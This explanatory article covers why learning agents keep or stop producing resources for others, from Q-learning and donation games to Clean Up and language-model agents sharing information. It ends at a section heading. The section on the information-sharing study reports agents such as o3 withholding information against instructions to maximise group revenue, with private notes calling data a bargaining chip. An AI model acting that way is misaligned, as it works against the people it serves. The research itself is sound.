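# How learning agents come to produce resources for others without direct benefit, and whether it lasts

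## What it means to produce for others without benefit

In game theory and biology, cooperation is behaviour that gives something to someone else. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and people write documentation that strangers will use. Such behaviour is hard to explain when it leaves the giver worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates the problem with vervet monkeys. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns the others but draws the predator's attention to itself, so a monkey that keeps quiet and listens should do better. Natural selection should therefore remove the callers, but vervet monkeys still give alarm calls.

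Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in learning agents, which are programs that change their behaviour in response to rewards or experience. An early example is *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), which placed two such agents in a small simulated world where each earned reward for collecting apples. Either agent could also fire a beam that removed the other for a while, though firing earned no reward in itself. The agents learned to gather side by side when apples were plentiful and to fire when apples grew scarce. They learned both behaviours from the reward and their surroundings, without being programmed to be peaceful or aggressive. The question is whether such agents will also learn to produce things for others without direct benefit, and whether they will keep doing so.

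### How reward changes behaviour

A learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that takes it from observation to action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, with later reward usually counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the reduction, so a reward one step away counts γ times its size and a reward two steps away counts γ² times. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and that at γ = 0, only the present step's reward counts. Much of what a producer gets back arrives late, so its value to the producer depends heavily on γ.

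In value learning, the agent keeps a score for each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest score. The standard method is Q-learning, named after the table of scores, Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a the action. After each step the agent moves the score of the action it took part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

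Here s′ is the situation that follows, and the "max" term is the best score available there. The learning rate α sets how far the score moves. Suppose cooperating has a score of 0, α is 0.1, γ is 0, and the agent cooperates and receives 2. The score rises to 0.2, then to 0.38 after a second reward of 2. An agent that always took its highest-scoring action might never discover a better one, so the learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε, the exploration rate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-scoring one 5% of the time.

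Policy-gradient learning, the other of the two large families that *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) distinguishes, adjusts the policy directly. The agent has a set of adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network, that determine the probability of each action. It uses the rewards it has received to estimate which small change in those numbers would raise its expected return, then makes that change. For example, an agent that cooperates half the time and finds that cooperating brought more than it usually gets will start to cooperate slightly more often. Because these estimates are noisy, many versions also learn a running estimate of the return from each situation and compare each outcome with it. These are called actor-critic methods, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the running estimate of the return.

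In its basic form, neither method includes a term for what other agents receive, so a gift affects the giver's learning only if it changes the giver's own reward, now or later. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so the best action can change while an agent is still estimating it.

Agents built on large language models often learn in a looser sense. The model stays fixed while the agent acts, but the agent uses a record of earlier rounds to make its next choice.

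### Two games

Most exact results about costly giving come from two small games. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, use both. In the donation game, two agents each choose whether to cooperate, which costs the cooperator c and gives the other agent b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these, the row agent's first:

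| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents cooperate by producing, each gets 2, and if both defect by withholding, each gets 0. But an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and an agent facing a defector gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, the agent gets 1 more by defecting, because it avoids the 1 it would lose by producing. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

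The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In the version that Leibo and colleagues tell, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and two if both testify; if only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. This version is a donation game because staying silent adds one year to a suspect's own sentence and takes two years off the other's, whatever the other does, so c = 1 and b = 2. Not every Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game, since what a player loses by cooperating can depend on what the partner does.

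*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that when everyone in a population of N agents plays everyone else, the average defector earns c + b/(N − 1) more than the average cooperator. The gap exceeds c because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift, and so has one fewer cooperator among its partners than a defector has. With ten agents, and with b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 1.33. An agent that copies whoever earns most responds to that gap, while an agent that compares its own two actions, as a Q-learner does, faces a gap of exactly 1. Both gaps favour defection here, but imitation and learning from one's own rewards can lead to different behaviour in other games.

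The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of k participants may contribute an amount c to a pot. Contributions are multiplied by r, a number between 1 and k, and divided equally among all k participants, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution therefore adds rc to the amount shared, but the contributor gets back only rc/k, which is less than c because r is less than k.

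Suppose there are five participants, with r = 3 and c = 1. If all contribute, each gets 3 back and nets 2. If one withholds while the other four contribute, the pot holds 12 and everyone receives 2.4, which the one that withheld keeps in full. It is better off by 0.4, the part of its contribution that it would not have got back. With r still at 3, a contributor gets back 30% of its own contribution in a group of ten and 3% in a group of a hundred. Contributing benefits the group because r is above 1, but it is a loss for the contributor because r is below k. If r were larger than k, contributors would get back more than they put in, and there would be no dilemma.

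A public goods game between two agents can be equivalent to a donation game. If each agent can put 4 into a pot with r = 1.5, a contribution of 4 becomes 6, of which 3 goes to the partner and 3 comes back. The contributor loses 1 and the partner gains 3, so this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

### Four meanings of "no benefit"

Producing without benefit to oneself can mean different things, and an explanation that works for one meaning often doesn't help with another. We can separate the meanings by asking how producing, compared with not producing, changes the producer's own reward, first at the moment of production and then afterwards.

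| | Producer's reward at once | Producer's reward later |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly production** | falls | no change |
| **Free production** | no change | no change |
| **Repaid production** | falls or no change | rises |
| **By-product production** | rises | any |

Costly production is the donation game played once with a stranger. Producing lowers the agent's own reward, so self-interested learners tend to stop. Free production is the same game with the cost c set to 0, so producing doesn't change the agent's reward. Repaid production brings no direct gain, meaning no reward from the act itself, but the producer later receives something from the recipient, a third party or a shared resource. This return may not cover the cost. With a discount factor of γ, a return of 3 one step later is worth 3γ now, which exceeds a cost of 1 only if γ is greater than one third.

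By-product production is easy to explain because the agent serves itself and others happen to gain, as when an animal joins a flock for its own safety and makes its neighbours safer too. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how much the agent's own benefit matters. Pairs of blue jays did not learn to cooperate when the rewards followed a Prisoner's Dilemma, but did when cooperating gave each bird a larger reward whatever its partner did.

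Imitation and individual learning can lead to different behavior in by-product production. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an action that gives the actor 10 and its partner 20. If the partner does nothing, the actor ends up with 10 and the partner with 20, so an observer who copied the higher earner would stop acting. But the actor is still 10 better off than if it had done nothing, so an agent that learns from its own rewards would keep acting.

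Biologists classify these behaviours differently. The scheme associated with W. D. Hamilton, as *War and peace* presents it, classifies a behaviour by whether it raises or lowers the lifetime reproductive success of the actor and of the recipient. The four categories are mutual benefit, selfishness, altruism and spite. Free production fits none of them, because each effect must be either positive or negative. Repaid production counts as mutual benefit if it raises the producer's lifetime success, so most models of "reciprocal altruism" are not about altruism in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The lifetime total is the right quantity for biologists studying what selection favours, but timing also matters for a learner, because it has to discover the delayed return and also discounts it.

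Real examples seldom sit squarely in one row.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated world called Clean Up with both people and learning agents. Five players earn one reward for each apple they pick. The apples grow in an orchard, more slowly as pollution builds up in a separate river, and stop growing once pollution passes a threshold. Cleaning the river earns no reward and carries no penalty, but it takes time that the player could have spent picking apples. Some of the benefit returns to the cleaner as later apples, but the other four players can pick those too, so the cleaner may well get back less than they gave up. Cleaning is thus a public goods contribution with a delayed return. For an agent with γ = 0, which gives no weight to future rewards, it is only a loss. If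 the others clean only when they see someone else cleaning, the cleaner's return grows, though the physical act is the same.

Sending a colleague a file looks like free production, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a setting in which it is. Ten language-model agents hold different pieces of information and earn revenue by completing tasks that need pieces held by others. A sender keeps its own copy, messages cost nothing, and an agent's payoff depends only on the tasks it submits itself, so sending doesn't change the sender's payoff. But the experimenters also instruct every agent to maximise the group's revenue, and by that measure sending when asked is strictly better than withholding. Which row the act belongs in therefore depends on whether one counts the sender's payoff or the group's revenue. In an office, it would belong in a different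 row again, because finding the file takes the sender a minute and the colleague may return the favour.

**Feeding one's offspring.** Feeding the young is costly production when measured in food, because the parent has less to eat. But biologists measure benefit in offspring, and by that measure the parent benefits. Leimar and McNamara therefore treat care by two parents as a by-product case, in which both invest in a project that benefits each of them. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a costly gift to another relative when b times the relatedness exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, it favours giving to a full sibling (relatedness one half, so 1.5 against 1) but not to a grandchild (one quarter, so 0.75). This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a learning agent. If its reward is the food it eats, feeding the young reduces its reward unless a designer includes their welfare in the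 reward.

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces a simulated world called Fruit Market, where some agents are better at producing apples and others at producing bananas. They can offer to swap fruit at rates from one for three to three for one, so an apple farmer that earns more reward from eating bananas has reason to grow apples for others. This is repaid production, and the repayment is unusually safe. As *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises the rules, the environment carries out the swap automatically once an agent accepts an offer, so neither side can take the other's fruit and keep its own. The farmer can also eat any apples it fails to trade. Without the automatic swap, a farmer that handed over its apples first would be in the position of a donor in the donation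 game, with no guarantee of getting anything back.

### Equilibrium, learning and lasting

An equilibrium is a set of behaviours, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In the donation game played once, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and an agent that switches from it to cooperating drops from 0 to −1. If c is 0, no agent can affect its own payoff, so every combination of giving and withholding is an equilibrium. When the same agents meet repeatedly, each agent's behaviour is a whole rule, such as "cooperate until the other defects", and pairs of rules that keep production going can also be equilibria. Some of these are high-trust equilibria, in which agents produce before any return is secured and with little checking.

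Whether cooperation is an equilibrium, whether learners reach it, and whether they stay there are three separate questions. Cooperation can be an equilibrium even if learners never reach it or don't stay there.

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs and on the rules the agents can follow, so one can work it out mathematically without training any agents.

Whether learning agents reach a cooperative equilibrium depends on where they start and how they learn. Geng and colleagues ran Q-learners on the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With the game unchanged, agents that started from defection switched to cooperation sooner when each update averaged over fewer experiences. They also found that Q-learners can settle into cooperating most of the time in the one-shot donation game, where cooperation is not an equilibrium.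 This happens when the agents' initial value estimates are sufficiently optimistic and they explore too little to correct them. In worlds like Clean Up, an agent must also learn to walk to the river and aim its cleaning tool before it can cooperate at all.

Whether cooperation lasts depends on what happens after a disturbance, such as a chance mistake, continued learning, or the arrival of an agent that takes without giving. Leimar and McNamara distinguish whether a population prevents rare alternatives from spreading from whether it returns to its original behaviour after being pushed away from it. Under tit-for-tat, the rule that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, cooperation can be an equilibrium and still be easily lost. Among tit-for-tat players, an agent that always cooperates earns just as much as the rest, so nothing stops retaliation from fading away, and an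 exploiter stands to gain more as it fades.

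## Why self-interested learners stop producing at a cost

An agent that produces in the one-shot donation game gives up reward and gets nothing for it. Reinforcement learning will usually train such an agent to stop. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent learns only from its own reward.
2. Producing lowers that reward by c, whatever the other agents do.
3. Nothing that happens later depends on whether the agent produced. The other agents behave the same way afterwards, and so does the environment.
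4. The agent keeps trying both actions and estimates correctly what each one brings.

If all four conditions hold, learning lowers the rate of production towards zero. Q-learners don't always estimate the value of both actions correctly, and they can go on cooperating as a result.

### The gradient and the two scores

Suppose an agent produces with probability p and its partner produces with probability q. The agent's expected payoff in the donation game is then

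bq − cp

The derivative of the agent's payoff with respect to p is −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, raising p by 0.1 lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 per round, whether the partner always produces or never does. A policy-gradient learner changes p in the direction that raises its payoff, so it keeps lowering p. Since b doesn't appear in the derivative, making the resource ten times as valuable to the partner would not slow the decline. The derivative of the two agents' summed payoffs is b − c, or 2 here, so an agent trained on that sum would learn to produce more.

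The equations that Geng and colleagues derive for actor-critic learning also give the speed of the decline. In the donation game, p changes at the rate −κcp(1 − p), where κ combines the learning rate with a setting for how sharply the policy favours better actions. If κc is 0.1 per update, an agent takes about 46 updates to fall from producing 99% of the time to 50%, and about 46 more to fall to 1%. The decline is gradual at first because this kind of policy changes slowly when it is nearly certain to choose one action.

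A Q-learner reaches the same result by comparing two scores, one for each action. In the one-shot game, both actions lead to the same situation, so the future-reward term, including the discount factor γ, is the same in both scores and cancels out. Geng and colleagues show that cooperating therefore ends up worth exactly c less than defecting, at every exploration rate. Because this difference doesn't depend on γ, a patient agent has no more reason to produce than an impatient one.

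When two agents with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 have settled into defecting, each still cooperates 5% of the time through exploration. This gives the other agent an average of 0.15 per round, or 0.3 in total after discounting future rounds. Defecting then scores 0.3 and cooperating scores −0.7. Production stays at 5% while ε is 0.1, and reaches zero only if ε does.

The same argument applies to the public goods game, where the loss from contributing is c(1 − r/k) instead of c. In the earlier example with five participants, this loss is 0.4.

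### What has to change for production to continue

If costly production continues, at least one of the premises must be false. This gives us a way to sort the known explanations.

| Why production continues | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| The agent's reward includes what others receive | It learns only from its own reward |
| Producing is free or pays the producer at once | Producing lowers its reward |
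| A partner, a third party or a shared resource repays it | Nothing later depends on the act |
| It misjudges what its actions bring | It estimates both actions correctly |

Meeting the same partner repeatedly doesn't change the result unless the partner responds to what the agent did and the agent gives enough weight to that later response. Geng and colleagues also studied agents that meet repeatedly and remember the last round. If both always cooperate regardless of what happened, cooperating is still worth c less than defecting in every situation, because the partner will cooperate next time anyway.

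### A false equilibrium

As mentioned earlier, Q-learners can nevertheless settle into mostly cooperating in the one-shot donation game. Geng and colleagues show that this false equilibrium exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.42. Many experiments use exploration rates far below that.

This can happen when two identical agents start with the same scores, with cooperating scored higher than defecting. Both cooperate in nearly every round and update the score for defecting only in the rare rounds when they explore. Defecting in those rounds earns a high reward because the partner is usually cooperating, so its score slowly rises until it passes the score for cooperating. Both agents then switch to defecting, and their rewards fall sharply. The score for defecting drops quickly because they now update it in almost every round. The score for cooperating barely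 changes because they rarely cooperate, so it still reflects the high rewards of the earlier rounds. It is soon the higher score again, and both agents go back to cooperating.

The two scores end up balanced, even though defecting would always earn an agent 1 more. At ε = 0.1, Geng and colleagues' formulas give cooperating the higher score about 97% of the time, and the agents cooperate in about 92% of rounds.

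A correlation between the agents' choices misleads them. At these settings, the partner cooperates in about 95% of the rounds in which the agent cooperates, but in only about 62% of those in which it defects, because many of its defections fall in the short spells when both have switched to defecting. Multiplied by b = 3, this difference of one third makes cooperating look better by 1, which exactly offsets the cost. But the agent's choice has no effect on the partner's choice in the same round. Their choices are correlated because their scores rise and fall together.

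More exploration weakens this correlation. The agents defect more often while the partner is cooperating, and cooperate more often while the partner is defecting, so they learn more accurately what each action does. The largest difference that switching together can produce is (1 − ε)². The false equilibrium can exist only if b times this difference exceeds c, which gives the threshold above. At ε = 0.1, the largest possible difference is 0.81, well above the one third needed. At ε = 0.5, it is only 0.25, so cooperating can look better by at most 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1. Learning can then settle only on mutual defection.

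Agents' starting scores also affect whether they end up in the false equilibrium. When exploration is very rare, they always reach it if cooperating starts with the higher score. They also reach it if defecting starts with the higher score, as long as the starting score for cooperating is above the payoff from mutual defection. That payoff is close to 0, so a small positive score can be enough.

The derivation covers two agents that start with identical scores, learn from every round and change their scores in small steps. Agents with different scores would not switch at the same moments, so the effect may be weaker for them. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that hint at a similar effect. Two Q-learners with ε = 0.01 played a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b =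 1.2 and c = 0.2. Some cooperation persisted even among short-sighted agents, which give little weight to being repaid. The threshold for those payoffs is 0.59, so too little exploration may explain the cooperation, but the review doesn't test this.

### Clean Up

The same incentives operate in simulated worlds. In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learners, whose policies are neural networks, in several such worlds (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*). In the simplest, two agents occupy separate rooms and one of them has all the apples. That agent can press a button that moves its uneaten apples to the other room, but self-interested learners did not press it.

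A self-interested agent may not help another even when it would give up very little by helping. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), one agent is trapped in a box, and the other can either release it or eat from an endless supply of apples. The second agent loses only the moment it takes to open the box. Once training had settled, the self-interested agent opened it in 0% of runs.

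Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game described earlier, is harder to analyse because cleaning brings the cleaner some later benefit. According to *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), each game lasts 1,000 steps and begins with the river just too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Players can also fine each other, which reduces the fining player's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

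The loss from cleaning therefore depends on how many others clean, rather than being a fixed c, and no one can work it out from the rules alone. Hughes and colleagues measured it by training two kinds of agent and comparing their earnings in groups with different mixes of the two. Some agents could not clean, which forced them to free-ride, and the rest got a small reward for the group's success so that they would clean. According to the later study of reputation by Hughes and colleagues, an agent did better when everyone cleaned than when nobody did, but if the four others were cleaning, it earned more by free-riding than by joining them.

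But when nobody else cleans, a free-rider gets nothing, so it loses nothing by cleaning. The collapse argument therefore applies to Clean Up only while enough others are cleaning. We should expect self-interested learners to clean too little, but not necessarily to stop altogether.

The baseline was a group of five agents, each of which learned independently from its own reward with an actor-critic method called A3C. These agents failed to find outcomes that were good for the group. Hughes and colleagues show this in learning curves, and Jaques and colleagues give figures. The baseline reached a final collective reward of 89, compared with 275 for agents with an added aversion to unequal rewards and 392 for the best agents with an added reward for influencing others. The baseline agents must have done some cleaning, since no apples grow without it, but they earned less than a quarter of what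 the best of these agents earned.

Cleaning is hard to learn, as Hughes and colleagues point out, because its benefits arrive late and an agent has trouble connecting them with the act. But it also mattered a great deal that the baseline agents were rewarded only for their own results. When Jaques and colleagues added the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, at 0.85 of their full weight, the group's total reward rose. The world and the learning method were the same, so agents could learn to clean under those conditions.

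How group-minded agents divided the work also shows why self-interested ones don't copy them. In *D3C* (2020), agents trained on the group's total reward always split into two cleaning the river and three eating apples. In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, whenever agents trained on others' rewards earned more than 20 points in total, at least one of them earned zero or less. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to keep cleaning if it earned so little.

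Other researchers ran into the same failure. *Should I tear down this wall?* gave some agents a reward of 1 for each unit of waste they removed, because standard algorithms didn't produce the cleaning agents it needed. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), purely selfish agents again performed worst of the methods compared. Scores are not always comparable between papers, because the rules differ. For example, cleaning takes only time in the original game, but the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) deducts 1 from an agent's reward for each use of the cleaning beam, which brings it closer to the donation game.

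The learners of 2018 were small networks that began with no knowledge of the game. Today's language models can read the rules and reason about them, but *OpenSocialJax* (2026) found a similar decline when it put them in a variant of Clean Up. The agents cleaned actively at first, but over successive trials they increasingly left the work to others, until only a few were still cleaning. After a successful trial, some agents concluded in their notes that the river would stay productive without them, which may explain the decline.

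## When giving is free and brings the giver nothing

In Clean Up, an agent that leaves others to clean the river gains time to pick apples. When helping is free, an agent gains nothing by refusing, so we can't predict that self-interested learners will stop producing, but they also have no reason to start.

In the donation game, an agent's expected payoff is bq − cp, where p is how often it gives and q is how often its partner gives. When c is 0, the payoff is bq, which doesn't depend on p, so its derivative with respect to p is zero.

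In this case, a policy-gradient learner has no average tendency to give more or less, but its individual updates are not zero. If it gives in a round when its partner also happens to give, it receives a reward of 3. A simple version of the method then makes giving more likely, although the learner's own gift did not cause the reward. These chance updates cancel out on average, but in a single run they can move an agent's probability of giving far from its starting value.

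A Q-learner's scores for giving and withholding settle near the same value, so noise determines which is higher. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives in either 95% or 5% of rounds, and can switch between the two rates. Two Q-learners with identical scores may tend to give, because the correlation that made cooperating look profitable in the donation game no longer has to outweigh a loss to the giver.

Even a bonus of 0.01 per gift gives the agent a reason to give every time, and a penalty of 0.01 gives it a reason never to give. But learners respond slowly to such small differences. Under actor-critic learning, giving would take about 4,600 updates to fall from 99% to 50% with a penalty of 0.01, compared with about 46 with a penalty of 1, and noise could easily hide such a slow trend.

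Whether a gift is free can depend on the rules. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two ways for Q-learners to give each other reward. In one, the giver receives a penalty equal to the gift. In the other, it gives from a fixed budget without a penalty.

If an agent gets the same reward whether or not it gives, its choice depends on its starting policy, chance, and habits it learned in situations where giving affected its reward. A language model has many such habits from its training, and it also receives instructions that can affect its choice.

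### Ten agents with information to share

Yadav and colleagues use an information-sharing game to test what language models do in this position. Sending information is free, and the agents are instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. The ten agents hold different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales data. Each agent always has two tasks to work on. Each task requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000.

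The game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents act in random order within each round. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task and costs the sender nothing.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that requests its pieces in one round can submit in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents should finish about 200 tasks. Agents that Yadav and colleagues programmed to follow this policy finished 204 on average, slightly more because the pieces gradually spread and agents needed fewer requests.

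Eight language models then played the game, with the same model playing all ten agents each time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 161 tasks, or 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, while o3, a more capable model from the same company, finished only 34 tasks, or 17%.

Across the eight models, the correlation between performance in the game and a general measure of capability was only 0.16. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is better evidence that a more capable model can do worse.

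### Unwilling or unable

A group can fail at this game because its agents refuse to share, or because they forget to ask for pieces or to submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece on each agent's behalf, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The results, as percentages of the 204-task ceiling, were these:

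| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. The opposite was true of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which did very well when the system sent the pieces for them but badly when sending was up to them. Yadav and colleagues therefore conclude that these models' main problem was withholding.

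Withholding even some pieces can greatly reduce the number of tasks finished, because each task needs all four. If each piece had an independent 60% chance of arriving, all four would arrive only 13% of the time. Agents can repeat their requests, so the real loss is smaller, but the need for all four pieces helps explain why o3 answered about 60% of requests and still finished so few tasks.

The test doesn't completely isolate unwillingness. When requests were automatic, the agents still had to submit their own tasks, and o3 submitted only 43% of those for which it held all the pieces, compared with 100% when sending was automatic. An agent loses its own revenue when it leaves a finished task unsubmitted, so o3's failure to submit can't be a refusal to help others.

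Unwillingness explains o3-mini's results even less well. The model finished about three times as many tasks when it had to make its own requests as when the system made them automatically. It still answered 77% of the automatic requests, but it submitted only 61% of its finished tasks, compared with 95% when it made its own requests. The extra requests may have overwhelmed it.

### What the agents wrote about sharing

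On each turn, the agents also wrote a private note explaining their strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of the notes by o3 and 8% of those by GPT-5-mini, but in none by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

The game has no market, yet o3 and GPT-5-mini often wrote about trades and bargaining positions. One o3 agent called a piece of information a bargaining chip. Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could keep what it needed. Senders keep their copies, so it would have lost nothing by sending first. Its plan seems to come at least partly from misunderstanding the rules.

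Bargaining could make sense for an agent that cared only about its own revenue. Sharing a piece is free, but the agents remember earlier rounds and respond to one another, so an agent might gain later by sharing a piece or by holding it back to trade. When the agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue, though, bargaining only causes delay.

These notes are not direct evidence of what caused the agents' behaviour because, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, a model may write a justification for a choice it made for other reasons. The notes also don't explain why o3-mini did poorly. It finished only 27 tasks on average in the runs that produced its notes, but just 0.1% of those notes contained this language, so its problem in those runs was probably not deliberate withholding.

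### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the game.

**Explicit instructions.** They added the best policy to the agents' instructions: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. This raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157 and DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166. The payoffs hadn't changed, so the general instruction to cooperate had evidently left these models unsure what to do, or less inclined to do it.

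The sender received a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information it shared truthfully, but nothing for duplicates. With the bonus, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100, a much larger gain than with explicit instructions. GPT-5-mini improved by 75% and DeepSeek-R1 by 47%.

The bonus is small compared with the $10,000 for a task, but a task needs four pieces, so the senders could earn up to $4,000 between them. The bonus also changes sharing from free production to by-product production, so even a selfish agent should share.

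Even with the bonus, o3 finished only about half of the possible tasks. The bonus also did more than make the agents more willing to help. The share of requests that o3 answered rose from 60% to 69%, while the share of finished tasks that it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. The results only partly support Yadav and colleagues' suggestion that bonuses help unwilling models and instructions help incapable ones. Of the three models that the automation test had classed as unwilling, only o3 gained most from the bonus.

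**Less information about others.** They hid the other agents' revenues, in case a visible ranking encouraged competition. GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled, though only from 12 tasks to 25, and o3-mini's rose by 29%. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell by 15%, but its results varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance. They also hid system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so we can't tell how much hiding the revenues mattered.

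### Other limits on free sharing

Longer games didn't solve the problem. Over 30 rounds, o3 finished 80 of a possible 314 tasks, still only about a quarter. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76% of the maximum in 10 rounds, 46% in 20 and 68% in 30, and the length of the game doesn't easily explain these differences. Yadav and colleagues ran each model only five times in the main experiment, and some of this variation is probably noise.

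Doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 hurt some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro still finished 73% of the possible tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than it had with 10 agents, even though nearly twice as many were possible. More agents mean more messages to read and answer, so sharing can get harder even when it is free.

All eight models date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Every group used a single model, so the experiment did not test how a model that shares freely would do among models that withhold. The models also did not change during the game, so the results reflect habits they already had. Further training on each agent's own revenue might strengthen or weaken those habits.

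Helping can also stop being free when an agent has little time. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that language-model agents did spontaneous favours in 86% of tasks, but in none when turns were scarce. The rate of helping rose back to 87% when the experimenters asked the agents to help.

### Hidden gifts

Reinforcement learners that start with no habits or instructions have to discover from reward alone that giving is worthwhile. This can be difficult even when they lose nothing by giving and eventually benefit from it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) shows this difficulty in a small game called the Manitokan task. The game is named after a practice among the Plains Indigenous nations of North America, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

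Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares around its position. Each agent has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent receives 0.5 for opening its own door, and if both doors are open within 150 steps, each receives a further 1. The first agent to find the key should open its door and then drop the key for the other. The other agent can't tell whether the key it finds is a gift or has been lying there since the start, which is why Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift.

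This is a borderline case of free production. Once an agent has opened its door, it loses nothing by dropping the key and receives nothing at that moment. If its partner later opens the other door, the giver gains 1, so the gift is repaid production with a delay. But if the partner hasn't yet learned to use the key, the giver gets nothing back, so early in training, when neither agent has learned much, giving is close to free production in the strict sense.

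A simplified calculation shows why this makes learning hard. Suppose that after using the key, an agent drops it with probability p, and that if it does, its partner opens the other door 40 steps later with probability q. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Malenfant and Richards used, a reward of 1 after 40 steps is worth 0.67 now. The gift therefore adds 0.67pq to the giver's expected return, and the derivative with respect to p is 0.67q. This slope, which is the agent's incentive to give, is 0.60 if the partner succeeds 90% of the time but only 0.03 if it succeeds 5% of the time. The partner can improve only by practising with the key, which it can't do if the first agent keeps it.

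Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for teams. For example, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN combine the agents' action scores into one score for the team, while MAPPO trains the agents with a shared critic. Agents trained with any of the nine ended up earning the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random.

Agents acting at random sometimes drop the key where the other agent can find it. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, a method that encourages exploration, stopped dropping the key entirely. Those trained with MAPPO learned to open their own doors but then almost never dropped the key.

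Malenfant and Richards suggest that the team methods failed partly because agents often dropped the key before using it and earned nothing, which obscured the value of dropping it after use. The methods may also have had trouble with the basic task of opening a door, which would make them unlikely to learn the value of leaving the key for another agent. When Malenfant and Richards trained a single agent to find a key and open one door, a standard deep Q-learner succeeded less than half the time, even after an extensive search for better settings.

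### Seeing one's own past actions

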